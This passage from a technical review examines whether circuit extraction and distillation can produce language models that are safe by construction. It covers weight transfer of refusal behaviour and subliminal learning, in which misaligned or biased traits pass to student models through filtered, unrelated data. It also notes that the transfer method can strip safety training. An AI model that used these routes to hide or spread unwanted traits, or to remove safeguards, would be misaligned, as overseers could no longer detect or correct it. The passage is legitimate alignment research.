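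It is much less effective at exclusion, however. Turning off a labelled concept removes that concept's direct contribution to the output, but the same information could still reach the output through an unknown concept or the residual. The layers that determine which concepts become active are as hard to read as those of any other transformer, so a user could learn that "medical advice" contributed to an answer without learning why the model gave bad advice rather than good.

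### What extraction rules out

Extraction comes closest to satisfying the proposal's fifth condition, that the student contains nothing else that could produce unwanted behaviour. A deleted component cannot respond to any input, including inputs nobody has tested. If only two attention heads remain, information about earlier words can reach the model's prediction only through them, whatever the prompt. In the quote closer, the attention weights are never negative and add up to one, so the head's output lies between the smallest and largest values it reads. This bound holds for every possible input, as the strong sense of "aligned by construction" requires, but it guarantees very little about behaviour.

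Some of the original model remains after deletion. Mean ablation replaces each deleted component with a constant, its average output. This can matter because the persona experiments misaligned models by adding a fixed direction to their activations. If a deleted component had added such a direction on most of the task's prompts, its average would still add it on every prompt. None of these studies reports this, and anyone could check for it by comparing the constants with known persona directions. OpenAI's models also have a table that adjusts the output according to the latest token. The pruning masks do not cover this table, so an extracted quote-closing circuit would still contain its roughly 4.2 million entries, although each has a simple meaning.

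The retained components are a bigger problem. Judging by its size, the smallest Greater-Than model kept about three MLP layers and two heads, which together have some 14 million weights. GPT-2 Small used those layers for many other tasks, and deleting the rest of the model does not erase what they store. Most of what remains is probably harmless. Giving a harmful answer to a medical question takes considerable competence, and a model this small is likely to produce nonsense instead. This is the strongest point in favour of extraction, but it depends on the task being simple enough for such a small model.

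Inputs close to the intended task are more dangerous, because the extracted model is still competent there. Drori's circuits that followed the wrong rule gave fluent, confident and wrong answers to same-gender sentences. If someone extracted a refusal circuit using dangerous requests that were all phrased as questions and harmless ones that were all phrased as instructions, pruning might keep a circuit that refuses questions. That circuit would pass every test drawn from the same data but comply with dangerous instructions, even ones the original model would have refused.

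This is easier to rule out in a smaller circuit. Someone can read all nine edges of the quote closer and work out what it will do with an unfamiliar string. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace the bracket counter through its 1,500 edges without examples of the task as a guide. Nobody has read the 14 million weights left in the Greater-Than model, so the case for its safety on unfamiliar inputs still rests on testing.

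## Training a student to copy the teacher's circuit

An extracted circuit keeps the teacher's weights, but a trained student does not, so researchers have to show separately that the student does the task in the same way. Several methods now constrain the student's internal activations for this purpose. Whether these constraints are needed depends on whether training a student only to match the teacher's outputs also reproduces the teacher's circuit.

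### How output distillation changes a circuit

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams compared the 12-layer GPT-2 Small with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. They mainly tested the models on continuing a number sequence within filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They found each model's circuit by ablation, keeping the components whose removal reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit retained about 80% of its model's logit difference when it ran alone.

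The two circuits have a similar structure. One attention head links each number to the numbers before it, a later head carries the sequence to the final token, and a third head works with the MLP layers to produce the next number. The student depends on each of these heads much more than the teacher does. The table shows how much of the logit difference disappeared when Haskins and Adams ablated each head.

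| What the head does | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the final token | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | no such head |

The student also merged and discarded MLP layers. One of its layers resembles two of the teacher's, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and seems to perform the functions of both. Another of the teacher's layers slightly biases the output towards repeating the last number, which is a mistake, and the student has no close counterpart to it. Restructuring can therefore improve a mechanism, but a student may equally drop a part it rarely needs on its training text, and that part could be a safeguard against rare requests.

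The student lost the ability to identify indirect objects. GPT-2 Small had a logit difference of 3.26 in favour of the right name, while DistilGPT2 had −0.29, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. DistilGPT2 still has heads whose attention patterns resemble the teacher's, including a counterpart to a name mover, but that head attends to the right name much more weakly. A student can therefore contain recognisable pieces of a circuit without the circuit working.

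The student also relied on fewer components than its teacher in a larger pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. Minitron's developers deleted half of the teacher's 32 layers, then trained the remaining layers on 94 billion tokens to match the teacher's outputs. Minitron did the number task slightly better than its teacher. But Haskins and Adams found eight components in Minitron that each reduced the logit difference by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two in the teacher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 1.89% of the student's components caused a drop of more than 10% when ablated, compared with 0.66% of the teacher's.

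Averaged over all components, the student's loss exceeded the teacher's by 1.4 percentage points in the Llama pair and by 9.2 in the GPT-2 pair. The gap may be smaller in the Llama pair because of size, or because Minitron started with its teacher's layers. Any network with half as many layers is also likely to show some concentration. Comparing the students with equally small models trained without a teacher would show how much of the concentration comes from distillation.

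This concentration should make circuits easier to find. Backup heads obscured the importance of GPT-2 Small's name movers, and a student with few backups would have less of this problem. The concentration also makes the student more fragile, because no other head takes over when the one important head fails on an unusual input.

### Scoring how similar two mechanisms are

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams devised a score for it. They pair each teacher component $c_T$ with the student component $c_S$ whose activations are most similar, and compute

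$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of pairs, $S$ is the similarity of their activations, and $I$ is a component's influence, meaning the damage from ablating it divided by the largest such damage in the same model. The paper calls this an alignment metric, where "alignment" means matching.

By this score, similar performance is a poor guide to similar mechanisms. On the number task, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 although the two models' logit differences were 2.2 apart. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and its student DistilBERT had logit differences only 0.9 apart but scored lower, at 0.89.

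A high score is weak evidence that distillation preserved a circuit. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.92 on identifying indirect objects, a task the student cannot do, probably because the score averages over every component and most components have almost no influence in either model. Suppose 100 pairs of components all have similar activations ($S = 1$), and influence agrees for 95 pairs but differs by 0.8 for the five that matter. The score is then (95 + 5 × 0.2)/100 = 0.96. A score used to check a safety circuit would have to average over only the components in that circuit.

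Other comparisons have produced mixed findings on what output distillation preserves. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that when students learn to classify, they closely mimic how their teachers use features. The students may still have restructured the circuits, since two networks can use the same features but connect them differently. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students copied their teachers' behaviour inconsistently. When they did copy it, they often agreed disproportionately with the teacher's wrong answers.

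### Swapping activations during training

Matching outputs cannot distinguish between two ways of adding three numbers. If one model computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$, while another computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$, both give the same answer on every ordinary input, such as 6 for 1, 2 and 3. Replacing the intermediate sum reveals the difference. When each model's intermediate sum from a run on 10, 20 and 50 is inserted into its run on 1, 2 and 3, the first model gives 30 + 3 = 33 and the second gives 70 + 1 = 71.

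Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, turned this test into a training objective. They call the swap an interchange intervention, and it is activation patching applied to two models in parallel. Let $S_{N\leftarrow x_1}(x_2)$ be the student's output on input $x_2$ when its activations $N$ have the values they took on another input, $x_1$. A map $\Pi$ assigns to each set of student activations a corresponding set in the teacher. The new term in the loss is

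$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x_1,x_2} \text{CE}\big(S_{N\leftarrow x_1}(x_2),\; T_{\Pi(N)\leftarrow x_1}(x_2)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions. Training changes only the student.

Wu and colleagues used a 12-layer BERT, which predicts a hidden word in a sentence, as the teacher. In their example, $x_2$ is "I ate some ___" and $x_1$ is "The water ___ solid". Both models process $x_2$ with a few of their activations replaced by those from $x_1$. If the teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", the loss pushes the student towards "pizza". At every training step, they swapped the activations of one randomly chosen student layer at 30% of the token positions. They added this loss to three ordinary ones, for predicting the hidden word, matching the teacher's outputs and matching its last-layer activations.

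The swaps also improved the students' performance in ordinary use. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between, fell from 15.7 to 13.6 for a six-layer student and from 29.5 to 24.9 for a three-layer one. It was lowest when $\Pi$ covered every student layer. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, the six-layer student's rate of exact answers rose from 70.2% to 72.0%. These scores are averages over 15 runs, so the improvements are unlikely to be luck, but they do not measure how well the student's internal activations track the teacher's on new swaps.

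Interchange training is easy to apply because it doesn't require a known circuit, but it also doesn't select what the student copies. A student that matched the teacher on every swap would reproduce all of the teacher's processing, including any that is unwanted. For the proposal to work, $\Pi$ would have to cover only the circuit for the wanted behaviour.

### How circuit distillation pairs heads

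Circuit distillation is selective in this way. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had studied. They used Llama 3 models, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In entity tracking, the model reads where several objects are and completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the". In the theory-of-mind task, it reads a story in which one character may not have seen what another did, and answers a question about what the first character believes.

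To strengthen the teacher for entity tracking, the researchers first fine-tuned it on arithmetic, which earlier work had found to improve the existing entity-tracking circuit. Its accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.85. For theory of mind, they fine-tuned a teacher on general instructions. They then located the relevant attention heads, using path patching for entity tracking and ablation-based patching for theory of mind.

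The next problem is deciding which student head should copy which teacher head, since the models differ in size and their heads have no common numbering. Wadhwa and colleagues pair heads by the damage that ablation does. Let $P_s$ be the student's normal accuracy, $P_s^{-h}$ its accuracy without head $h$, and $P_t^{-h'}$ the teacher's accuracy without head $h'$. They compute

$$\Delta_s(h) = P_s - P_s^{-h}, \qquad \Delta_t(h') = P_s - P_t^{-h'}$$

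and pair $h$ with the teacher head that minimises

$$d(h,h') = |\Delta_s(h) - \Delta_t(h')|$$

Both formulas subtract from the student's accuracy, even when scoring a teacher head. On entity tracking, the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy is 0.72. If removing a student head lowers that to 0.66, the head scores 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. The best match is a teacher head that also scores 0.06, which means removing it lowers the teacher's accuracy to 0.66. But the teacher's normal accuracy is 0.85, so removing that head lowers it by 0.19, about three times the student's drop. A teacher head whose removal lowered accuracy by only 0.06, to 0.79, would score 0.72 − 0.79 = −0.07 and be a worse match.

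In fact $P_s$ cancels, leaving

$$d(h,h') = |P_t^{-h'} - P_s^{-h}|$$

so the rule looks for ablations that leave the two models equally accurate. This has an odd consequence when the teacher is much better than the student. If no single ablation brings the teacher down to the student's level, every student head gets the same partner, the teacher head whose removal does the most damage.

The rule also compares only the sizes of effects. Removing a head that finds the right box could do as much damage as removing one that fetches the object from it, and the rule would then pair the two. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the pairing as heuristic and expect that better methods are possible.

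### How it compares activations

Wadhwa and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two heads group a set of prompts. Subtracting one paired head's activation from the other's would be meaningless, because the activations can have different lengths, and even heads of equal size may store the same information along different directions.

Take $m$ prompts and record a head's activation at the final token of each one. The student head's activations form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the teacher head's form the rows of $Y$. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are both $m \times m$ tables, in which the entry for two prompts measures how similarly the head responds to them. Then

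$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $H$ removes averages, and the trace, tr, sums the products of corresponding entries in the two tables. The result is 1 if the heads group the prompts the same way and 0 if their groupings are unrelated.

When each activation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose a student head gives 1, 0 and −1 on three prompts and a teacher head gives 1, 1 and −2. The sum of products is 3 and the sums of squares are 2 and 6, so CKA is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75. If the teacher head gives −2, 0 and 2 instead, CKA is exactly 1, even though the teacher's values are double the student's with the signs reversed.

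This tolerance is necessary for comparing models of different sizes, but it also means that two heads can get a high value because they distinguish prompts identically, even if later layers use their outputs in opposite ways.

The complete loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \big(1 - \text{CKA}(K_s^{(c)}, K_t^{(c)})\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy against the teacher's answers, the sum covers the paired heads, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With a task loss of 0.40 and two pairs whose CKA values are 0.4 and 0.7, the total is 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.85. Training lowers this number by changing only the student's circuit heads, and the key and value weights that some of them share with neighbouring heads. Everything else stays frozen.

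### Accuracy after circuit distillation

The table gives accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student. "Circuit" is the accuracy with every attention head outside the circuit ablated.

| | Entity tracking | Circuit | Theory of mind | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Output distillation, all weights | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
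| CKA term only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Circuit distillation, random pairs | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Circuit distillation, whole layers | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Circuit distillation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On entity tracking, circuit distillation closed about three-quarters of the gap between student and teacher, while output distillation closed a little under half. Output distillation improved the accuracy of the circuit, when run alone, by only 0.01. The student evidently improved by changing other components, the kind of restructuring that Haskins and Adams describe. Restricting training to the circuit heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 0.75 without the CKA term, and adding the term raised it to 0.79. So about half of the circuit's improvement comes from choosing which weights to train, and half from making them resemble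 the teacher's.

The random-pair control is the best evidence that the pairing matters. When Wadhwa and colleagues paired teacher and student heads at random, accuracy fell well below the student's starting accuracy. The ablation rule must therefore capture something useful about the heads, even though it compares only how much damage ablating them causes. Whole-layer matching, which doesn't pair heads, came within 0.03 of circuit distillation on entity tracking.

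The theory-of-mind results are less convincing. The student improved by 0.07 but remained 0.11 behind its teacher. Its lead over whole-layer matching was only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Some figures also differ by about 0.01 between the paper's main table and its appendix. Circuit distillation did beat training on the teacher's answers alone by statistically significant margins on both tasks. However, the significance tests compare the models' answers to the same questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

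On its own, the CKA term raised entity tracking only from 0.72 to 0.73 and lowered theory of mind from 0.58 to 0.55. This suggests that copying the circuit's activations is not enough to transfer the ability, and that the student also needs the teacher's answers to learn how to use those activations.

### Whether the mechanism moved

Wadhwa and colleagues checked whether the 1-billion-parameter student worked like its teacher, since higher accuracy doesn't prove that it does. On entity-tracking prompts held out of training, average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone. CKA between unpaired heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so the student's heads had come to resemble their own partners in particular.

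The training optimised CKA directly, so two other measurements are more informative. In the teacher, certain heads retrieve the answer by attending from the final token to the object in the correct box. In the three head pairs with the strongest teacher heads of this type, the student heads put 37% of their attention on the correct object before training, 44% after training without the CKA term, and 56% after circuit distillation. Wadhwa and colleagues also repeated the path patching that had identified these heads, and ranked the paired heads in each model by their effect on the answer. The rank correlation between student and teacher was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training without the CKA term, and 0.55 after circuit distillation.

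Together these results are good evidence that the student acquired part of the teacher's mechanism. Its attention patterns and causal effects both shifted towards the teacher's, although the loss includes neither. But with a rank correlation of 0.55, many heads still differ in importance between the models, so the result falls well short of the proposal's fourth condition, that the student runs the same computation as the circuit. The match is also an average over prompts from a single task, and no term in the loss constrains the student's heads on other text. Reducing a penalty through training also does not rule out other computations in the way that deleting a connection does.

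The method requires three things: access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit, and a student that already shows a weak version of the ability. These are harder to meet for alignment than for tracking boxes. Researchers have no agreed circuit for honesty, and if a student must already be somewhat honest before anyone can pair its heads with the teacher's, the method strengthens honesty that the student learned elsewhere.

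Circuit distillation does even less for the fifth condition, that the student contains nothing else that could produce unwanted behaviour. It updated only 11% to 15% of the student's attention heads and none of its MLP layers. Training on the teacher's answers could even add an unwanted trait through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that show no sign of it. Wadhwa and colleagues present the small update as an advantage, which it is for adding one skill efficiently. Someone could instead try to distil a circuit into a small, freshly initialised network, but such a network lacks the weak version of the ability that the method needs to pair the student's heads with the teacher's.

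### Copying activations a student can use

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPMD* (on-policy mechanism distillation) that a student can have activations that resemble its teacher's and still be unable to use them, because its later layers learned to read a different format. The poor results of the CKA term on its own fit this argument.

In one experiment, researchers translated a teacher's activations into the student's format and inserted them while the student solved mathematics problems. A translator trained to minimise the distance between the two models' activations could severely disrupt the student's answers, while one trained to improve performance on the task made them substantially better at every insertion depth the researchers tried.

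Their method has two stages. In the first, they freeze both models and train a projector $P$ that adds information from the teacher's activation $h^T$ to the student's activation $h^S$:

$$\tilde h = h^S + P(h^T)$$

They adjust $P$ until the student, with this help, gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the teacher. In the second stage, they train the student to produce $\tilde h$ by itself, by minimising

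$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h^S - \tilde h\rVert^2$$

averaged over the chosen layers and over the tokens of text that the student writes, where $d$ is the length of the activation. "On-policy" refers to this use of the student's own text, which exposes it to the sort of mistakes it will make in use. The target $\tilde h$ comes from a frozen copy of the original student, so it doesn't shift during training. Afterwards they discard the teacher and the projector.

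Their students improved most on the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The table compares two students of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher specialised in mathematics. The fixed-translation method matches activations directly, without testing whether the student can use them.

| AMC accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 14.5% | 37.2% |
| Output distillation | 33.1% | 38.8% |
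| Matching through a fixed translation | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| OPMD | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Teacher | 91.6% | 91.6% |

The gain is large for the first student and small for the second. The second student also failed to beat fixed translation on a harder competition, the 2024 AIME. The AMC test has only 40 problems, but each figure averages 16 attempts at every problem. Shi and colleagues say they have not tried larger models or subjects other than mathematics and programming.

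The method gives up some fidelity to make the activations usable. The first stage requires only that the assisted student's outputs match the teacher's. The activations that achieve this need not represent the teacher's intermediate steps, so the training does not ensure that the teacher's mechanism is transferred. Shi and colleagues also match whole layers without identifying a circuit.

The student's learning seems to be spread across its layers. Copying only the trained weights of its first seven layers into a copy of Qwen3-1.7B without that training raised AMC accuracy from 14.8% to 31.9%, and copying only layers 8 to 14 raised it to 34.1%. The fully trained student reached 40.7%, so either group alone gave most of the improvement. This would be unlikely if the student had learned a compact circuit, so a student trained this way may be no easier to inspect than one trained on outputs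 alone.

### Moving weights between models

If two models have the same architecture, researchers can skip the training and copy weights directly. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, short for cross-model neuron transfer, do this with safety behaviours. Despite the name, the method moves individual weights. With donor weights $\theta_d$ and recipient weights $\theta_r$, the new model is

$$\theta' = \theta_r \odot (1 - m) + \theta_d \odot m$$

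where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the mask $m$ is 1 for a weight that moves and 0 for one that stays.

Choosing the mask requires an estimate of how much each weight contributes to the difference in behaviour between the two models. Zhao, Gong and colleagues imagine a straight line from the recipient's weights to the donor's and compute the gradient at $N$ points along it:

$$A_i = -\frac{\theta_{d,i}-\theta_{r,i}}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L(\theta^{(k)})}{\partial \theta_i}$$

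Here $\theta^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th point on the line. The loss $L$ is low when the model behaves like the donor on harmful requests and like the original recipient on harmless ones. The requests come in closely matched pairs, such as carrying out a phishing attack and protecting against one, so that the scores reflect harmfulness and not the topic. The weights with the highest scores are then moved from the donor to the recipient. EAP-IG estimates effects in much the same way, but it moves between two prompts instead of two models.

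The donor in the main safety test was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reliably refuses harmful requests. The recipients were two instruction-following models with the Llama 3 8B architecture and weak safety training, Hermes-2-Pro and a model from Salesforce. The researchers measured refusal accuracy, the share of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests that a model correctly refused or answered.

| | Weights moved | Refusal accuracy, transfer | Refusal accuracy, fine-tuning |
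|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-2-Pro | 0.023% | +44.7 points | +34.3 points |
| Salesforce model | 0.012% | +37.0 points | +33.5 points |

Hermes-2-Pro's refusal accuracy ended at about 95%, which means it had started near 50%, the score a model would get by answering every request. Its MMLU knowledge scores barely changed. This test is better than those in *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* because it included harmless requests. In the other two, a circuit that refused everything could have scored perfectly. Refusal accuracy was still 93.2% when the harmful requests used to locate the weights contained no questions, compared with 95.0% for a varied set.

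In a second experiment, on social bias, Zhao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on stereotyped sentences, then copied selected weights back from the original model. On a scale where 50 means no stereotyping, the score fell from 77.5 to 64.7, close to the original model's 65.7. Copying the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at 77.1. Because the donor was an earlier version of the recipient, the experiment shows that the method can find and undo a recent change, but not that a fairer model can improve an unrelated one.

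The method depends on the two models being closely related. To measure compatibility, the researchers replace a random 10% of the recipient's weights with the donor's and calculate the KL divergence between the recipient's outputs before and after. The divergence averaged 0.013 between Llama 3 8B and models derived from it, and 0.039 between those derivatives and Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of the same design. In another test, the less compatible donor transferred behaviour less effectively and damaged general ability more. The method therefore cannot move a safety behaviour into a student that is smaller or has a different design. The same procedure can also remove safety training, so its usefulness depends on who has access to the weights.

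Copying weights guarantees that the moved parts are identical to the donor's, which no training loss can guarantee. The computation they take part in may still differ, because over 99.9% of the weights around them belong to another model. It is also unclear from the scores what the moved weights compute. The recipient is still a full-sized model with nearly everything it had before, so the transfer adds a refusal behaviour without ruling out anything else the model might do.

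## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

A student can get unwanted behaviour from its starting weights or from its teacher. Experiments on what teachers pass on seem to conflict. In some, students pick up a teacher's traits from data that show no sign of those traits. In others, students learn a teacher's useful behaviour but not the abilities hidden in its weights. The proposal depends on students not acquiring a teacher's unwanted traits and abilities, so it matters under what conditions these fail to transfer.

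### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as the same model without the instruction, and after training it preferred owls. Traits also passed to students through code and written-out reasoning, and students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned.

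The strength of the effect varies widely. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 filtered examples from each of several tasks. When a teacher with a preference for whales wrote news summaries, its student named the whale as its favourite animal almost every time. The same procedure with giraffes had no effect.

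*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that training on numbers also changes how students represent images. Of 56 students, 53 came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, such as an animal or a colour, even when the teacher hated that trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can spread too. A teacher's preference for one colour made its student favour similar colours, so a test for one exact trait could miss part of what the student acquired.

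Abilities can also pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that learned an arbitrary input-output mapping from 50,000 examples. A student from the same base model acquired the ability from the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, even though the researchers had removed every cue related to the mapping.

### Why the starting weights matter

Transfer happens mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. When the starting weights match, one small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

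The argument is short. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ hold the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

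$$\Delta = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\delta$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\langle \Delta, \delta\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on $x$. If $\delta$ was a gradient step that reduced some loss, such as one that trains a preference for owls, the student's step reduces that loss too.

For example, take a model with two weights and one output. The teacher's training has changed the weights by (0.1, 0), and the output's derivatives on a given input are (2, 1), so the teacher's output is higher by 0.2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.04, 0.02). This reduces the student's distance from the teacher from 0.1 to about 0.063, even though the input is unrelated to the teacher's training.

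A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to $\delta$. Those differences dominate its training signal, and the overlap could have either sign. Even with shared starting weights, the step has to affect behaviour on other inputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) attributes this to the layers that both kinds of input pass through, and uses a kernel to measure how much an update on one kind of input carries over to another.

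The theorem covers a single step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three that mean nothing. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on a real digit, it classified an average of 55% of them correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

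At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's training loss, $g_{\text{distill}}$, with the gradient that would improve digit recognition, $g_{\text{trait}}$. The two overlapped positively on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. They then removed the overlap whenever it was positive:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{distill}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{distill}}, g_{\text{trait}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{trait}}$$

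Digit recognition fell to 10%, and the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. A tiny bias that accumulates over many steps therefore explains nearly all of the transfer in this network. But this remedy requires computing $g_{\text{trait}}$, which is possible only if the trait is known. Liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to their original values early in training, doesn't require knowing the trait, but it lowered digit recognition only to 49%.

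### Steering vectors and low-rank training

In language models, the change that passes from teacher to student can be surprisingly simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that most of it is a single steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the activations. They measured two average shifts in the residual stream over many prompts $x$:

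$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activation, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is an instruction such as "You love cats", and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction. The cosine similarity between $v_{\text{teacher}}$ and $v_{\text{student}}$ rose steadily as the student trained, but stayed at about 0.1 for a student of a neutral teacher. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ after training removed more than half of the acquired preference, so the vector is the main cause but not the only one.

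This account also explains why some traits do not transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the original model did not make it prefer those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

Some effects of a steering vector are easy to recognise, such as talk of cats, while others are specific to one model, such as slight changes in which numbers it chooses. Filtering removes the recognisable effects, but a student with the same weights can still learn the vector from the model-specific ones. For a different model, those number choices are not evidence of the same vector. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting number sequences written by Qwen teachers with the same traits.

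Transfer also depended on how the student trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. In all three models that Blank and colleagues compared, students acquired preferences only when training combined LoRA with an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately, such as Adam. Updating all the weights did not increase preferences above the original model's level. Plain gradient descent also failed, apparently because a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the consistent signal.

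Developers who update all of a model's weights aren't safe from this transfer. The digit network used no LoRA and still learned to recognise digits. Blank and colleagues also found that students could learn steering vectors when all their weights were trainable, though less consistently. They cite other researchers who got transfer with plain gradient descent, but could not reproduce that result themselves.

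### Learning from samples, distributions or scores

A student can learn from its teacher in several ways. Askin and colleagues, whose work on emergent misalignment appears above, compared three of them, using teachers that they had deliberately misaligned. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In off-policy distillation, it matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in that text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher only scores the tokens. Write $p_s(x_i)$ and $p_T(x_i)$ for the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $x_i$, given the tokens before it. The on-policy loss is then the average, over texts that the student writes, of

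$$\sum_i \log\frac{p_s(x_i)}{p_T(x_i)}$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, that token contributes log(0.2/0.4) ≈ −0.69. Training therefore pushes the student towards tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time. For the general prompts, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned text from the teacher's output before training students on the rest.

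| How the student learned | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Scores on its own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full distributions | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In a separate comparison in the same paper, the figure for full distributions on mathematics was 28.0%. In both comparisons, misalignment passed through every kind of harmless text, and filtering the student's own text did not help. In a Qwen model, removing 15% to 20% of the student's samples did not change the final misalignment rate.

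Askin and colleagues also varied the teacher and the text separately. The teacher determined the kind of misalignment, while the text affected how much of it passed to the student. Student models that learned from a teacher's probabilities on correct reference solutions to mathematics problems still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. In another test, a teacher trained on bad medical tutoring produced almost the same pattern of misalignment in its students whether the text was its own or came from a model with a different fault.

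A model can pass a trait to a student even when it gives only a single score for each whole answer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model judged a student's answers, and the student picked up the judge's trait through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

Distillation can pass on good traits too. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, using each of the three methods. All three reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level, and an aligned teacher succeeded even on text similar to what had caused the misalignment. This is encouraging, but the students had been aligned until shortly before, and restoring a disposition that earlier safety training established is probably much easier than creating one in a model that never had it.

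### Searching for an unknown trait

Most defences against subliminal learning require developers to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues propose a method, STIFLE, that does not. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects every student in much the same way, whatever the task, while the skills students learn depend on the task.

The teacher generates $m$ datasets for different tasks, and each one fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change. The matrix

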